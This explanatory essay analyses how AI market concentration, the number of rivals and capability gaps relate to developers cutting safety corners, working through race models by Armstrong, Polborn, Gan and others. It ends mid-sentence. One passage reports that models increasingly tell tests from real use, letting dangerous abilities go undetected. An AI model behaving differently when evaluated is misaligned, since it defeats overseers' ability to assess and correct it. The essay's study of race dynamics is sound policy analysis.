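# Which Measure of Competition in AI Matters for Safety Races

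## What do competition, concentration and corner-cutting mean in AI?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for computer chips, researchers, customers, and the prestige of having the most capable model. AI policy researchers have long worried that this rivalry makes AI less safe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain the worry in economic terms. Careful development takes time and money. If being first is valuable, even a company that would rather be careful has a reason to hurry. Its rivals have the same reason, so all of them may take risks that none would have chosen alone. Writers often call this a safety race, or a race to the bottom on safety.

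The pressure to cut corners presumably depends on how much competition there is, and the evidence on that seems to conflict. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry is concentrated by this measure, and becoming more so.

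Model scores suggest the opposite. Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, gives Anthropic's model 65 points on its Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Even the order is open to dispute, because *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first on a different set of professional tasks that same month. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, describes the leading models as "nearly indistinguishable from one another".

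### Four layers of competition

Both pictures can be accurate because they describe different things that companies own or make. It helps to separate four layers of AI competition.

At the compute layer, firms compete for chips and for the buildings and electricity to run them. Researchers often measure this capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. At the frontier model layer, a small group of frontier developers competes to have the most capable model. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability at a given date. At the talent layer, firms compete to hire and keep the people who know how to train these models. At the application layer, firms that sell products such as chatbots and coding assistants compete for users and revenue.

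One company can be active at several layers. Google owns chips, trains frontier models and sells products built on them. Oracle owns a great many chips but is not a frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers but get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. OpenAI gets it mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. So Google supplies one of its closest rivals, and two of the three companies at the top of the model rankings are not among the five big chip owners. The 71% figure largely reflects who owns chips, rather than who uses them. The field looks much more competitive when measured by use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* counts the chips each developer uses, whoever owns them, and gives roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents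 for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic in December 2025.

Competition can also differ in strength within a single layer. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. Training a model is a huge fixed cost and running it for one more customer costs very little, so the biggest seller has the lowest average cost. They expected intense competition behind the frontier. Three years later, more than one firm still competes at the frontier, though the cost structure they described remains.

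### How regulators measure concentration

Concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold most of a market or resource. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, take each firm's percentage share, square it, and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Three firms with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give an HHI of 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. According to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, the value approaches zero when a market has many firms of similar size and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the biggest firm in the example has half the market but accounts for about two thirds of the total. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would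 produce the same value, which is about 2.6 here.

American regulators generally regard a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If a merger adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market, they presume that it is likely to increase market power. Combining two firms with shares a and b adds 2ab points, so a merger of the two smaller firms in the example would add 1,200. These thresholds come from guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023. After the change of administration, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal handbook updated in July 2026, describes them as still shaping merger review.

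Five firms of equal size produce an HHI of 2,000, so any market with five or fewer firms counts as highly concentrated under these thresholds, however hard the firms compete. Regulators chose the thresholds to flag mergers that might raise prices or reduce choice, and there is no particular reason to expect them to mark a change in how carefully firms test their models.

A more basic difficulty is that an HHI has to be calculated from shares of something. For compute, chips owned or used are a fairly natural choice. For applications there are several candidates, and Vipra and Korinek used estimated website visits to compare chatbots and company valuations to compare developers. For frontier models it is hard to see what the shares would be, because capability scores don't divide up a fixed total. If a rival gains five points on an index, a leader with 65 points still has 65. Revenue can stand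 in for capability, but then the HHI describes sales, and the company that sells the most may not have the best model.

### Number, shares, gap and entry

When people call AI competitive, they may be referring to any of four quantities. The first is the number of rivals. The second is how the market is divided among them, which the HHI summarises. The third is the capability gap, which is how far one developer's best model is ahead of another's, in benchmark points or in months. The fourth is ease of entry, which is how quickly, and at what cost, a newcomer could join the market.

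These can come apart completely. Here are two invented markets with the same HHI.

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | 4 | 5 |
| Shares of revenue (%) | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 40, 15, 15, 15, 15 |
| HHI | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Capability gap | Leader 9 months ahead of the rest | All five within 2 weeks |

In market A, one developer has by far the best model but charges so much for it that it earns no more than the others. In market B, the models are practically the same, and the largest seller has a 40% market share because most businesses already use its office software. Both markets are plausible. When Artificial Analysis ranked more than 70 models in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score and the highest cost per task.

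Suppose that the developer with the best model in each market wants two more months for safety tests. In A it can take them and still release seven months before anyone else, but in B all four rivals could release first. The HHI is the same in both markets, and someone who looked at the individual shares would probably guess wrong about which developer has time for the tests, since A has the more even split and B has the dominant firm.

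Askell and colleagues make the same connection between gap and care in a footnote. In a race with no finishing line, where companies compete to stay ahead, the front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is. This claim covers only the leader, and a developer in third place may respond to a wide gap by gambling or giving up. Gaps also change much faster than market structure usually does. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led its capability index for about a year after March 2023, and that the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months.

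There is also dispute about how easily new firms can enter the AI market. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a senior Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant protection against newcomers, because outsiders were improving freely available models so quickly. Vipra and Korinek disagreed. They concluded that the barriers around the most capable models were high, because training was expensive and chips, data and skilled people were scarce. The engineer's claim was more plausible behind the frontier, where open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) let a new firm start without training a model from scratch. Ease of entry matters because a firm can feel pressure from rivals that do not exist yet. A single developer that expects a challenger within six months may be in more of a hurry than one of five developers that no new firm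 can challenge.

### What counts as corner-cutting

Corner-cutting, in the sense that matters for races, means taking less care than a developer would if it had no rivals. The comparison is needed because a developer can also be careless for reasons unrelated to competition, and Askell and colleagues give two. Customers find it hard to judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they will not reliably pay more for a safer one. And some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. A monopolist would face both problems, so poor safety work alone does not show that a race is under way.

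Outsiders can observe, at least in part, how much care a developer takes and whether that changes when competition does, but nobody can observe how much care the same developer would take without rivals. Four kinds of evidence are available, and each has a weakness.

The most obvious measure of corner-cutting is testing time: how many days pass between a model's completion and its release, and how many of those days outside testers get. A drop from two months to one week doesn't necessarily mean worse testing, because better automated tests can fit more work into a week and extra days may be less useful than they used to be. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

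The share of compute that a developer gives to safety work would show its priorities more directly, since chips running safety experiments are not training the next model. Outsiders rarely see this number. Epoch AI estimated from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving users, but the estimate does not show how much of the R&D half went to safety.

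Safeguards at release are easier to check. They include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use a model, and monitoring for misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This counts against the simplest version of the race story, because the companies added protection during close competition. It does not refute the story, because more dangerous models need stronger safeguards, and a list of new safeguards does not show whether protection kept up with the danger.

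The last kind of evidence is published reports, in which developers disclose information about their models and their plans for managing risk. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they intend to handle the risks of more capable models, but Stanford HAI found that frontier labs were disclosing less that year. These findings can both be true if companies wrote more about their procedures and less about the models themselves. Reduced disclosure does not necessarily mean carelessness, because a company may test a model thoroughly and keep the results to itself so that competitors learn nothing from them.

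### What a useful measure has to do

A measure of competition is useful for predicting corner-cutting if it reflects something that changes a developer's incentives, varies over time or between firms, and predicts how much care outsiders see developers take.

Some measures of competition can change without affecting developers' incentives to rush. If Amazon sold a large block of chips to Oracle and the same customers went on renting them, the HHI for chip ownership would change, but no frontier developer would have a new reason to hurry. The capability gap is a more promising measure, because a developer considering another month of tests has to ask whether a rival will release during that month. But even a tiny gap gives little reason to rush unless there is a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in users, data or revenue from releasing before rivals. Askell and colleagues admit that there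 may not be one in AI. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think that latecomers often do better.

A measure of competition must also vary to explain differences in testing. If the number of frontier developers stays at five for three years, that number cannot explain why tests became shorter in the second year, or why one of the five tests for longer than the others. An HHI has a single value for the whole market in any given month, so it cannot explain differences between developers in that month. The capability gap differs by developer and date, so researchers can use it to study both kinds of difference.

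The main difficulty is showing that a measure of competition predicts corner-cutting. Chips, capabilities, safety rules and public attention have all increased since 2023, so any measure of competition that also rose will correlate with all of them, whether or not it has an effect. Comparisons within one company are more informative. If a developer tests its models for less time when a rival is about to release than when no rival is close, its lead over that rival probably explains part of the difference.

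## Do more rivals make each developer less careful?

The number of rivals is the simplest measure of competition, and probably the one most people have in mind when they worry about a safety race. Its effect is hard to isolate in the AI industry because so much else has changed at the same time. It is easier to isolate in race models, which are formal models where developers trade safety for speed while competing to be first. A theorist can add one more developer to the model, hold everything else fixed, and work out how the others respond.

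In most such models, extra rivals make each developer less careful, but this result can reverse under a different assumption about who can cause a disaster.

### Taking risks to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can beat a more capable one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

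The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution improves a team's score by at most 1. If μ is 10, that rarely makes up for a difference in skill, but if μ is 0.5, recklessness matters more than skill.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can apply to companies as well as hostile nations, because it measures how much more a team gains from its own success than from a rival's. It therefore plays the role of the prize for arriving first.

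In the simplest case no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win, so it gains εse/μ. The cost is that it may now win with a more dangerous AI. That matters only if it does win, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice, the gain equals the cost:

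s = μ/(en)

If this value exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. When μ and e both equal 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers the probability to zero with two teams, but only to 60% with five.

An extra rival does not make cutting safety a more effective way to win the race, since the gain of ε/μ is the same for any number of teams. But it does make each team less likely to win, so each has less reason to worry about how dangerous its AI would be if it won. This argument depends on the model's assumption that only the winner's precautions matter.

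Information makes things worse. The table gives the probability of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that can see a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up. The number of teams then matters only because, with more teams, the top two are more likely to be close.

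Extra teams increase the danger except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, they reduce it. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the formulas give a danger of 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks then, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

### When two rivals are worse than ten

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gets a very different answer by changing who can cause the disaster. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player loosens them past some unknown point, its technology destroys everyone, whether or not that player would have won the competition. If nobody passes that point, the players compete for a prize, and the one with the strongest technology has the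 best chance of winning.

In this model, every player ends up with the same restrictions. A player that is stricter than the most reckless one reduces its own chance of winning without making anybody safer, so it relaxes its restrictions. The common level depends only on the player that wants the prize most. A newcomer can therefore lower standards for the whole group only if it wants the prize more than every existing player does.

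A newcomer of the second kind usually raises safety standards. Slightly looser restrictions are less likely to decide the contest when there are ten competitors than when there are two, so each player gains less from being reckless. Most of the harm a player risks stays the same, because a disaster is just as bad for that player however many others there are.

In Polborn's example, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a disaster, and risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. The parameter α (alpha) describes how strongly the contest favours the best technology. At α = 30, the calculated probability of catastrophe is 42% with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. At α = 3, the figures are 6.7%, 4.5% and 2.6%. Adding players lowers the risk in this example, but much less than making a technological lead less decisive does.

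The result requires that the prize be no larger than the loss from a disaster. Polborn considers this a mild condition, since a player for whom the prize was larger would accept a coin flip between the prize and a catastrophe. That seems right for a person thinking about extinction, but it is less obvious for a company, which can lose no more than it is worth and might become several times as valuable by leading the industry. If the prize is three times the loss, the same formula implies that a third player makes everyone more reckless, and that extra players make everyone more careful only from the fourth onward.

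Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium in this model too, because a player gains nothing by keeping its restrictions if everyone else has dropped all of theirs. The finding that extra players help applies to the safest equilibrium, but real developers might not settle on that one.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In both of these models, precautions slow a developer down but don't use up any resources. Real safety work needs chips and researchers that could have gone into the next AI system. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models that trade-off. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance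 of a catastrophe when AGI arrives.

They find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, a larger share of it goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous. A single firm that owned the whole pool would spend resources on speed only to enjoy the benefits earlier. When there are several firms, each can also use speed to win the prize before the others do.

Dividing computing power among more firms may also reduce the safety work behind the winning model, even if incentives don't change. Suppose one firm has 120 units of computing power and uses half of it for safety. If three firms have 40 units each and still use half for safety, the winner has only 20 units of safety work behind its model instead of 60. If the firms also cut safety's share to a quarter of their computing power, the winner has 10. Sharing safety research would recover some of the difference.

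The model also has a critical market size. Below it, a firm can expect to benefit from AGI. Above it, firms go on racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that the firm that builds AGI earns 300 if all goes well, that there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe costs every firm 100. With four equal firms, each expects

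0.6 × 300/4 − 0.4 × 100 = 5

With five firms, each has a smaller chance at the prize and an expected payoff of −4, so all five would prefer that nobody build AGI. But each firm stays in, because if it dropped out it would still face the catastrophe with no chance at the prize, for an expected payoff of −40.

Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account of the paper from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's authors work. Firms race because other firms are racing, and a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. On this view, a chief executive can consistently warn that AI could be disastrous, ask for regulation and keep spending billions on AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using different mathematics, borrowed from the pricing of investment options. It calls the conditions under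 which firms rush ahead despite an expected loss the "suicide region".

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer in the model. It also makes AGI safer below the critical size and more dangerous above it. The effect on safety depends on what a firm can expect if it doesn't win this month. If AGI is a good prospect on average, better-equipped firms will reach it soon anyway, so a firm loses little by waiting and can put more into safety. If AGI is a bad prospect, better-equipped firms bring a probable loss closer, which makes waiting worse than before and winning immediately more attractive.

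This result complicates proposals to slow AI by restricting chips. When there are only a few firms, a restriction could take away resources that would have gone partly into safety. Nobody can determine the critical size from market data, because it depends on the value of the prize, the damage a catastrophe would do and how well safety spending works. It is therefore unclear whether the number of frontier developers today is above or below it.

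### The cost of one month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the decision to slow down. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

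A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. The hazard at each moment is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Moving more slowly leaves more time for safety research before each new level of capability, but it also means more months spent with dangerous models. In Gan's baseline, the extra research time lowers the risk by more than the extra months raise it, so delay makes the industry safer.

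Four quantities determine whether a lab will accept a delay:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which is what a lab loses by being paid a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
- κ (kappa) measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. Gan uses 0.075, which means that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- π is the prize's share of everything that the labs stand to earn. If the prize is worth Π, and each lab is worth B without it, then π = Π/(Π + NB).

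Suppose that three labs are level and one of them considers waiting another month. Being paid later would reduce its expected payoff by 0.25%. Its chance of winning the prize would also fall, from 33.3% to about 31.7%. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times what a lab is worth without it, so the lower chance would reduce the lab's expected payoff by another 2.5%. For any number of labs N, the loss from being paid later is r, and the loss from the lower chance of winning is κ(N − 1)π/N.

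On the other side is the danger that the delay removes. Call the reduction in cumulative hazard V. Each lab contributes only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so when one lab waits, the hazard that everybody faces falls by V/N. All N labs benefit from this, but the lab that waited takes only its own benefit into account. It accepts the delay if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

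V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the threshold a month's delay must meet to be worthwhile. If all the labs waited together, no lab's chance of winning would change and the group would count the whole benefit, so the threshold would be just r. The table shows what happens when they choose separately.

| | Two labs | Three labs | Four labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nr (% a month) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
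| κ(N − 1)π (% a month) | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Hurdle (% a month) | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| Compute spent on capability research | 11% | 50% | 95% |
| Length of takeoff period (months) | 27.7 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 53% | 75% | 81% |

Each added lab makes the prize a smaller part of the total, so π falls from 0.6 to 0.5 to 0.43. But it also gives the other labs one more rival to take the prize from, and this effect is stronger. With four labs, research reaches the maximum that the model allows, and customers get no compute. No real company could run that way for long, but the labs in the model can because Gan leaves income from customers out of their payoff.

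A rule that set the same share of compute to be used for capability research at every lab would lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe to 6%. This would require a share of 0.06%, close to a ban. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the probability would still be 47%.

### The contest and the shared hazard

Labs in this model race because they are competing for a prize and because each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. A common rule would remove both reasons. Gan separates the two by removing one at a time.

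The contest's share of the problem depends on whether it is removed first or second. Removing it first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, or 91%. If labs first take full account of the danger that their own research creates, while still competing for the prize, the probability falls from 75% to 33%. Removing the contest after that accounts for 39% of the 69 points. The average over the two orders is 65%.

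The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs three times the reduction in hazard to accept the same private loss, and most of that loss comes from the contest. So neither the 91% nor the 39% is the true share, and a policy that weakened either cause would help a good deal.

Another reason for caution about the contest's share is that Gan did not measure κ. The value of 0.075 is the one that makes three labs choose to spend half their compute on capability research. At that level of spending, discounting and the shared hazard together account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3% hurdle, so the contest had to supply the rest. The assumption of one half is reasonable enough, and it is near Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI's research and development in 2025. But the model does not provide independent evidence that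 the contest drives labs to spend that much.

### Publishing everything

According to Gan, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. They would all be working from the same frontier, so a lab that did more research would bring every lab's arrival forward equally and could not improve its own chance of winning. It would also raise the hazard of that shared frontier. Its research would change the hazard and the arrival date in the same proportion, so it would weigh the two as the whole industry would.

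Gan's result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous because labs learn different things in the two models. In the older model, teams find out how capable their rivals are but cannot use what the rivals know, so a weak team has a strong reason to take risks. In Gan's model, teams get the knowledge itself, and no team is weak. A benchmark table shows labs how capable their rivals are, while a detailed paper on training methods gives them some of their rivals' knowledge.

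Real publication falls well short of this ideal. A release that comes six months late gives its developer a six-month head start, so part of the contest returns, and the same happens if a lab keeps some of its research private. Many open-weight models have both problems, because their developers choose when to release them and need not explain how they trained them. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, could also read the findings. The model also covers only catastrophes in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Publication could increase the separate danger of terrorists or criminals using the published methods.

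### Slowing down alone

If instead one of three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule and the other two are free to respond, Gan finds that those two also cut their research, but only from 50% of compute to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

Most of that improvement comes from the restrained lab itself. If its rivals had not reacted, the probability would still have fallen to about 61%, because one of the three sources of danger would have almost disappeared. The rivals' response lowers it by about another four points. Milder restraint does not prompt rivals to follow any more closely. A lab that cuts its research to 10% of compute on its own achieves 30% of the improvement that a common rule at the same level would.

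In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that can credibly commit to slower and safer development causes its competitors to slow down, and every firm may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if Π/B, the prize divided by what a lab is worth without it, is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. They speed up if it is smaller. With two labs, N(N − 2) is 0, so the other lab always slows down too. With three it is 3, which is the ratio Gan assumes, so rivals do not react to a small change. With four it is 8, so the same prize would lead the other three to speed up. If this is right, leading by example works best when there are few labs.

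A common rule would have to limit speed to have its full effect. Gan tests a rule that makes every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, but does not limit capability research. The labs respond by taking compute away from customers and racing harder. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also set the share of compute spent on capability research. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, to leave the race about as fast as before.

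### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% probability of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and several other inputs are assumptions. Quoting the 75% or the 6% as forecasts would be a mistake.

The conclusions depend on the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25%, the hurdle for three labs is 1.7% a month and a common rule removes only 21 percentage points of risk. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, an average of 44%, so the shared hazard is the larger cause. If the probability is below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because discounting and the shared hazard alone push labs past 50%. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are 5% to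 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than Gan's figure, but a lab whose leaders believe them would hurry even if it had little to gain from beating its rivals.

The finding that labs race harder when there are more of them also depends on the assumption that each lab's share of the industry's hazard shrinks as labs are added. In the baseline, each of three labs contributes a third of the hazard, and each of four contributes a quarter. A fourth lab therefore makes the other three less dangerous at any given speed, which gives each of them less reason to hold back. This simplifies the arithmetic, but it is an odd description of AI development, because one company's model does not become safer when another company starts training its own.

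Gan also tries the alternative, in which each lab's hazard stays the same when others enter. With the same values as before, the hurdle is 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. So each lab becomes less careful when the third one enters and more careful when the fourth and fifth enter. Polborn's formula gives the same pattern for a prize of the same size, because the part of the condition that describes the contest is algebraically identical in the two models, so an extra rival has the same effect on the value of a lead. Gan's baseline gives a different answer only because each lab's contribution to the danger also shrinks as others enter.

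The alternative seems closer to how labs work, so it's hard to say in general that more rivals make each developer less careful. More rivals can still raise total risk, because each new lab is another source of danger. In Gan's calculations, total risk rises with each added lab, from one to five, even when the individual labs are slowing down.

Another simplification is that each lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period. Real developers can see how their rivals are doing and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this with two firms that choose their speed at every moment under a shared risk of disaster. However, the outcome then depends on who is ahead as well as how many are racing.

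### New chips or divided chips

These models treat entry differently. In Gan's model, every lab has its own compute, so a fourth lab increases the industry's total by a third. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also study a case where total resources are fixed, so a new firm can only get resources that other firms would have used.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used about 4.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates, or an average of 1.5 million each. If three similar labs appeared with their own chips, the total would be 9 million. If the same six labs had to share the existing chips, each would have 750,000. The number of developers doubles in both cases, but in the second each lab would also move more slowly because it had less compute. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so a lab with half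 the chips would advance at about 71% of its former pace if its research share stayed the same. That would offset some of the extra pressure to race, though Gan does not calculate how much.

The AI industry is somewhere between the two. Chip production is growing quickly, but the capacity available to rent at any given moment is limited, so a new lab that signs a contract with a cloud company may be outbidding an existing one. Knowing where a newcomer got its chips therefore helps predict its effect.

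### Which market quantities enter the models

All of these models include the number of developers alongside the size of the prize and how much being ahead decides who gets it. This last factor is κ in Gan's model and α in Polborn's, and it corresponds to a low μ in the oldest model. Gan's results allow a rough comparison. Going from three labs to two reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, while keeping all three but halving either κ or the prize's share of the total reduces it to 49%. Making it easier for customers to switch to a later and better model could therefore reduce the risk as much as removing a competitor.

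The HHI does not appear directly in any of the models. Their main results are for developers of equal standing, and when shares are equal, the HHI only restates the number of firms. The HHI also contains no information about the prize or the value of a head start.

Unequal market shares could still matter through B, what a lab is worth if it survives without winning the prize. A lab with a large, profitable business has more to lose in a catastrophe than a small rival with little revenue, and raising B lowers Gan's hurdle. The small rival also has more to gain from a gamble. Applying this would require knowing which lab holds which share, which the HHI does not show.

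## Is a close race more dangerous than one with a clear leader?

Models of unequal races differ on whether a clear leader makes a race safer, mainly because they assume different things about what a follower can do. A developer that is well ahead has time for extra safety tests, which ought to make the race safer. But its lead may make a rival desperate, and that matters if the rival's AI could also cause a disaster.

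### What a lead buys

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the highest capability minus safety wins, suppose that two teams know each other's capability, that the leader is ahead by Δ (delta), and that e is their enmity. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the safety levels that the teams choose:

leader's safety = Δ/e

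follower's safety = (1 − e)Δ/e

If the lead, Δ, is larger than e, the leader chooses complete safety. With e at 0.8, the chance of disaster is 88% for a lead of 0.1, 50% for a lead of 0.4, and zero for a lead of 0.8.

The leader's safety level is exactly Δ higher than the follower's, so the leader uses its whole lead for safety and wins by the smallest possible margin. If it took any more care, the follower would overtake it. The follower stops cutting safety when winning with its own risky AI is worth no more to it than losing to a safer one. A given lead therefore leads to more safety when enmity is low, because the follower is more willing to let a careful leader win.

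### Followers that gamble

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which states can gain knowledge by waiting, and the follower as well as the leader can cause a disaster. Two states compete to deploy a powerful technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with some chance of moving up a level in every period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches level 3 can deploy safely. Below that level, an attempt may win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster for both sides. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e.

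In one of their examples, deploying at the limit of a state's knowledge carries an 11% risk of disaster, and deploying one level below the limit carries a 1% risk. Suppose also that each attempt to deploy the basic, level 1 version has a 14% chance of ending the race, in either a win or a disaster. On each attempt, a follower at level 1 then has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. A state at level 2 understands the same technology better, so it has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

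If two states are tied at level 2 and both wait, each has an even chance of losing, for an expected loss of e/2. Trying the basic version removes 14% of that loss but adds a 1% chance of disaster, so it is worth trying if 0.14 × e/2 is more than 0.01, or e is above about 0.14. A follower at level 1 that expects certain defeat can remove 14% of e by trying it, but must accept an 11% chance of disaster. It tries if e is above about 0.8.

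The table shows the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster if, as in the example, the chance of moving up a level is 1% per period.

| Cost of losing (e) | Who deploys early | One state ahead | States tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nobody | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | A leader, or both states if tied | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | Everyone, including a follower | 41% | 6.8% |

When losing is moderately bad, a close race is very slightly more dangerous than one with a clear leader. But when losing is almost as bad as a disaster, a gap is about six times as dangerous as a tie, because the follower gambles with technology it barely understands. The follower would become safer if it caught up.

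A follower also needs a reasonable chance of success before it will gamble. If its technology is too weak to affect the race much, it waits, however much it hates losing. Stafford and colleagues therefore expect frustrated but capable followers to be more dangerous than those that are hopelessly behind. Helping such a hopeless follower catch up could make the race more dangerous before making it safer.

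The model was written about states. Among companies, e is probably lower for a firm with other profitable businesses than for a specialised developer whose investors would leave if it fell behind. The same gap in benchmark points could therefore be harmless if the diversified firm is behind and dangerous if the specialised developer is.

Safer technology can also bring a follower into the race. In another example, with e at 0.3, the follower deploys its best version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%, and holds back if it is slightly higher. A small improvement that takes the risk from just above 17% to just below it makes each attempt safer but the race as a whole more dangerous. Larger improvements still help, because once everybody is deploying, there are no more followers to bring in.

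### What rivals know about each other

Both states in that model can see exactly how far ahead or behind they are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous, but the best performer there always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If one team's performance, meaning its capability minus its safety, is better than its rival's by d, its chance of winning is

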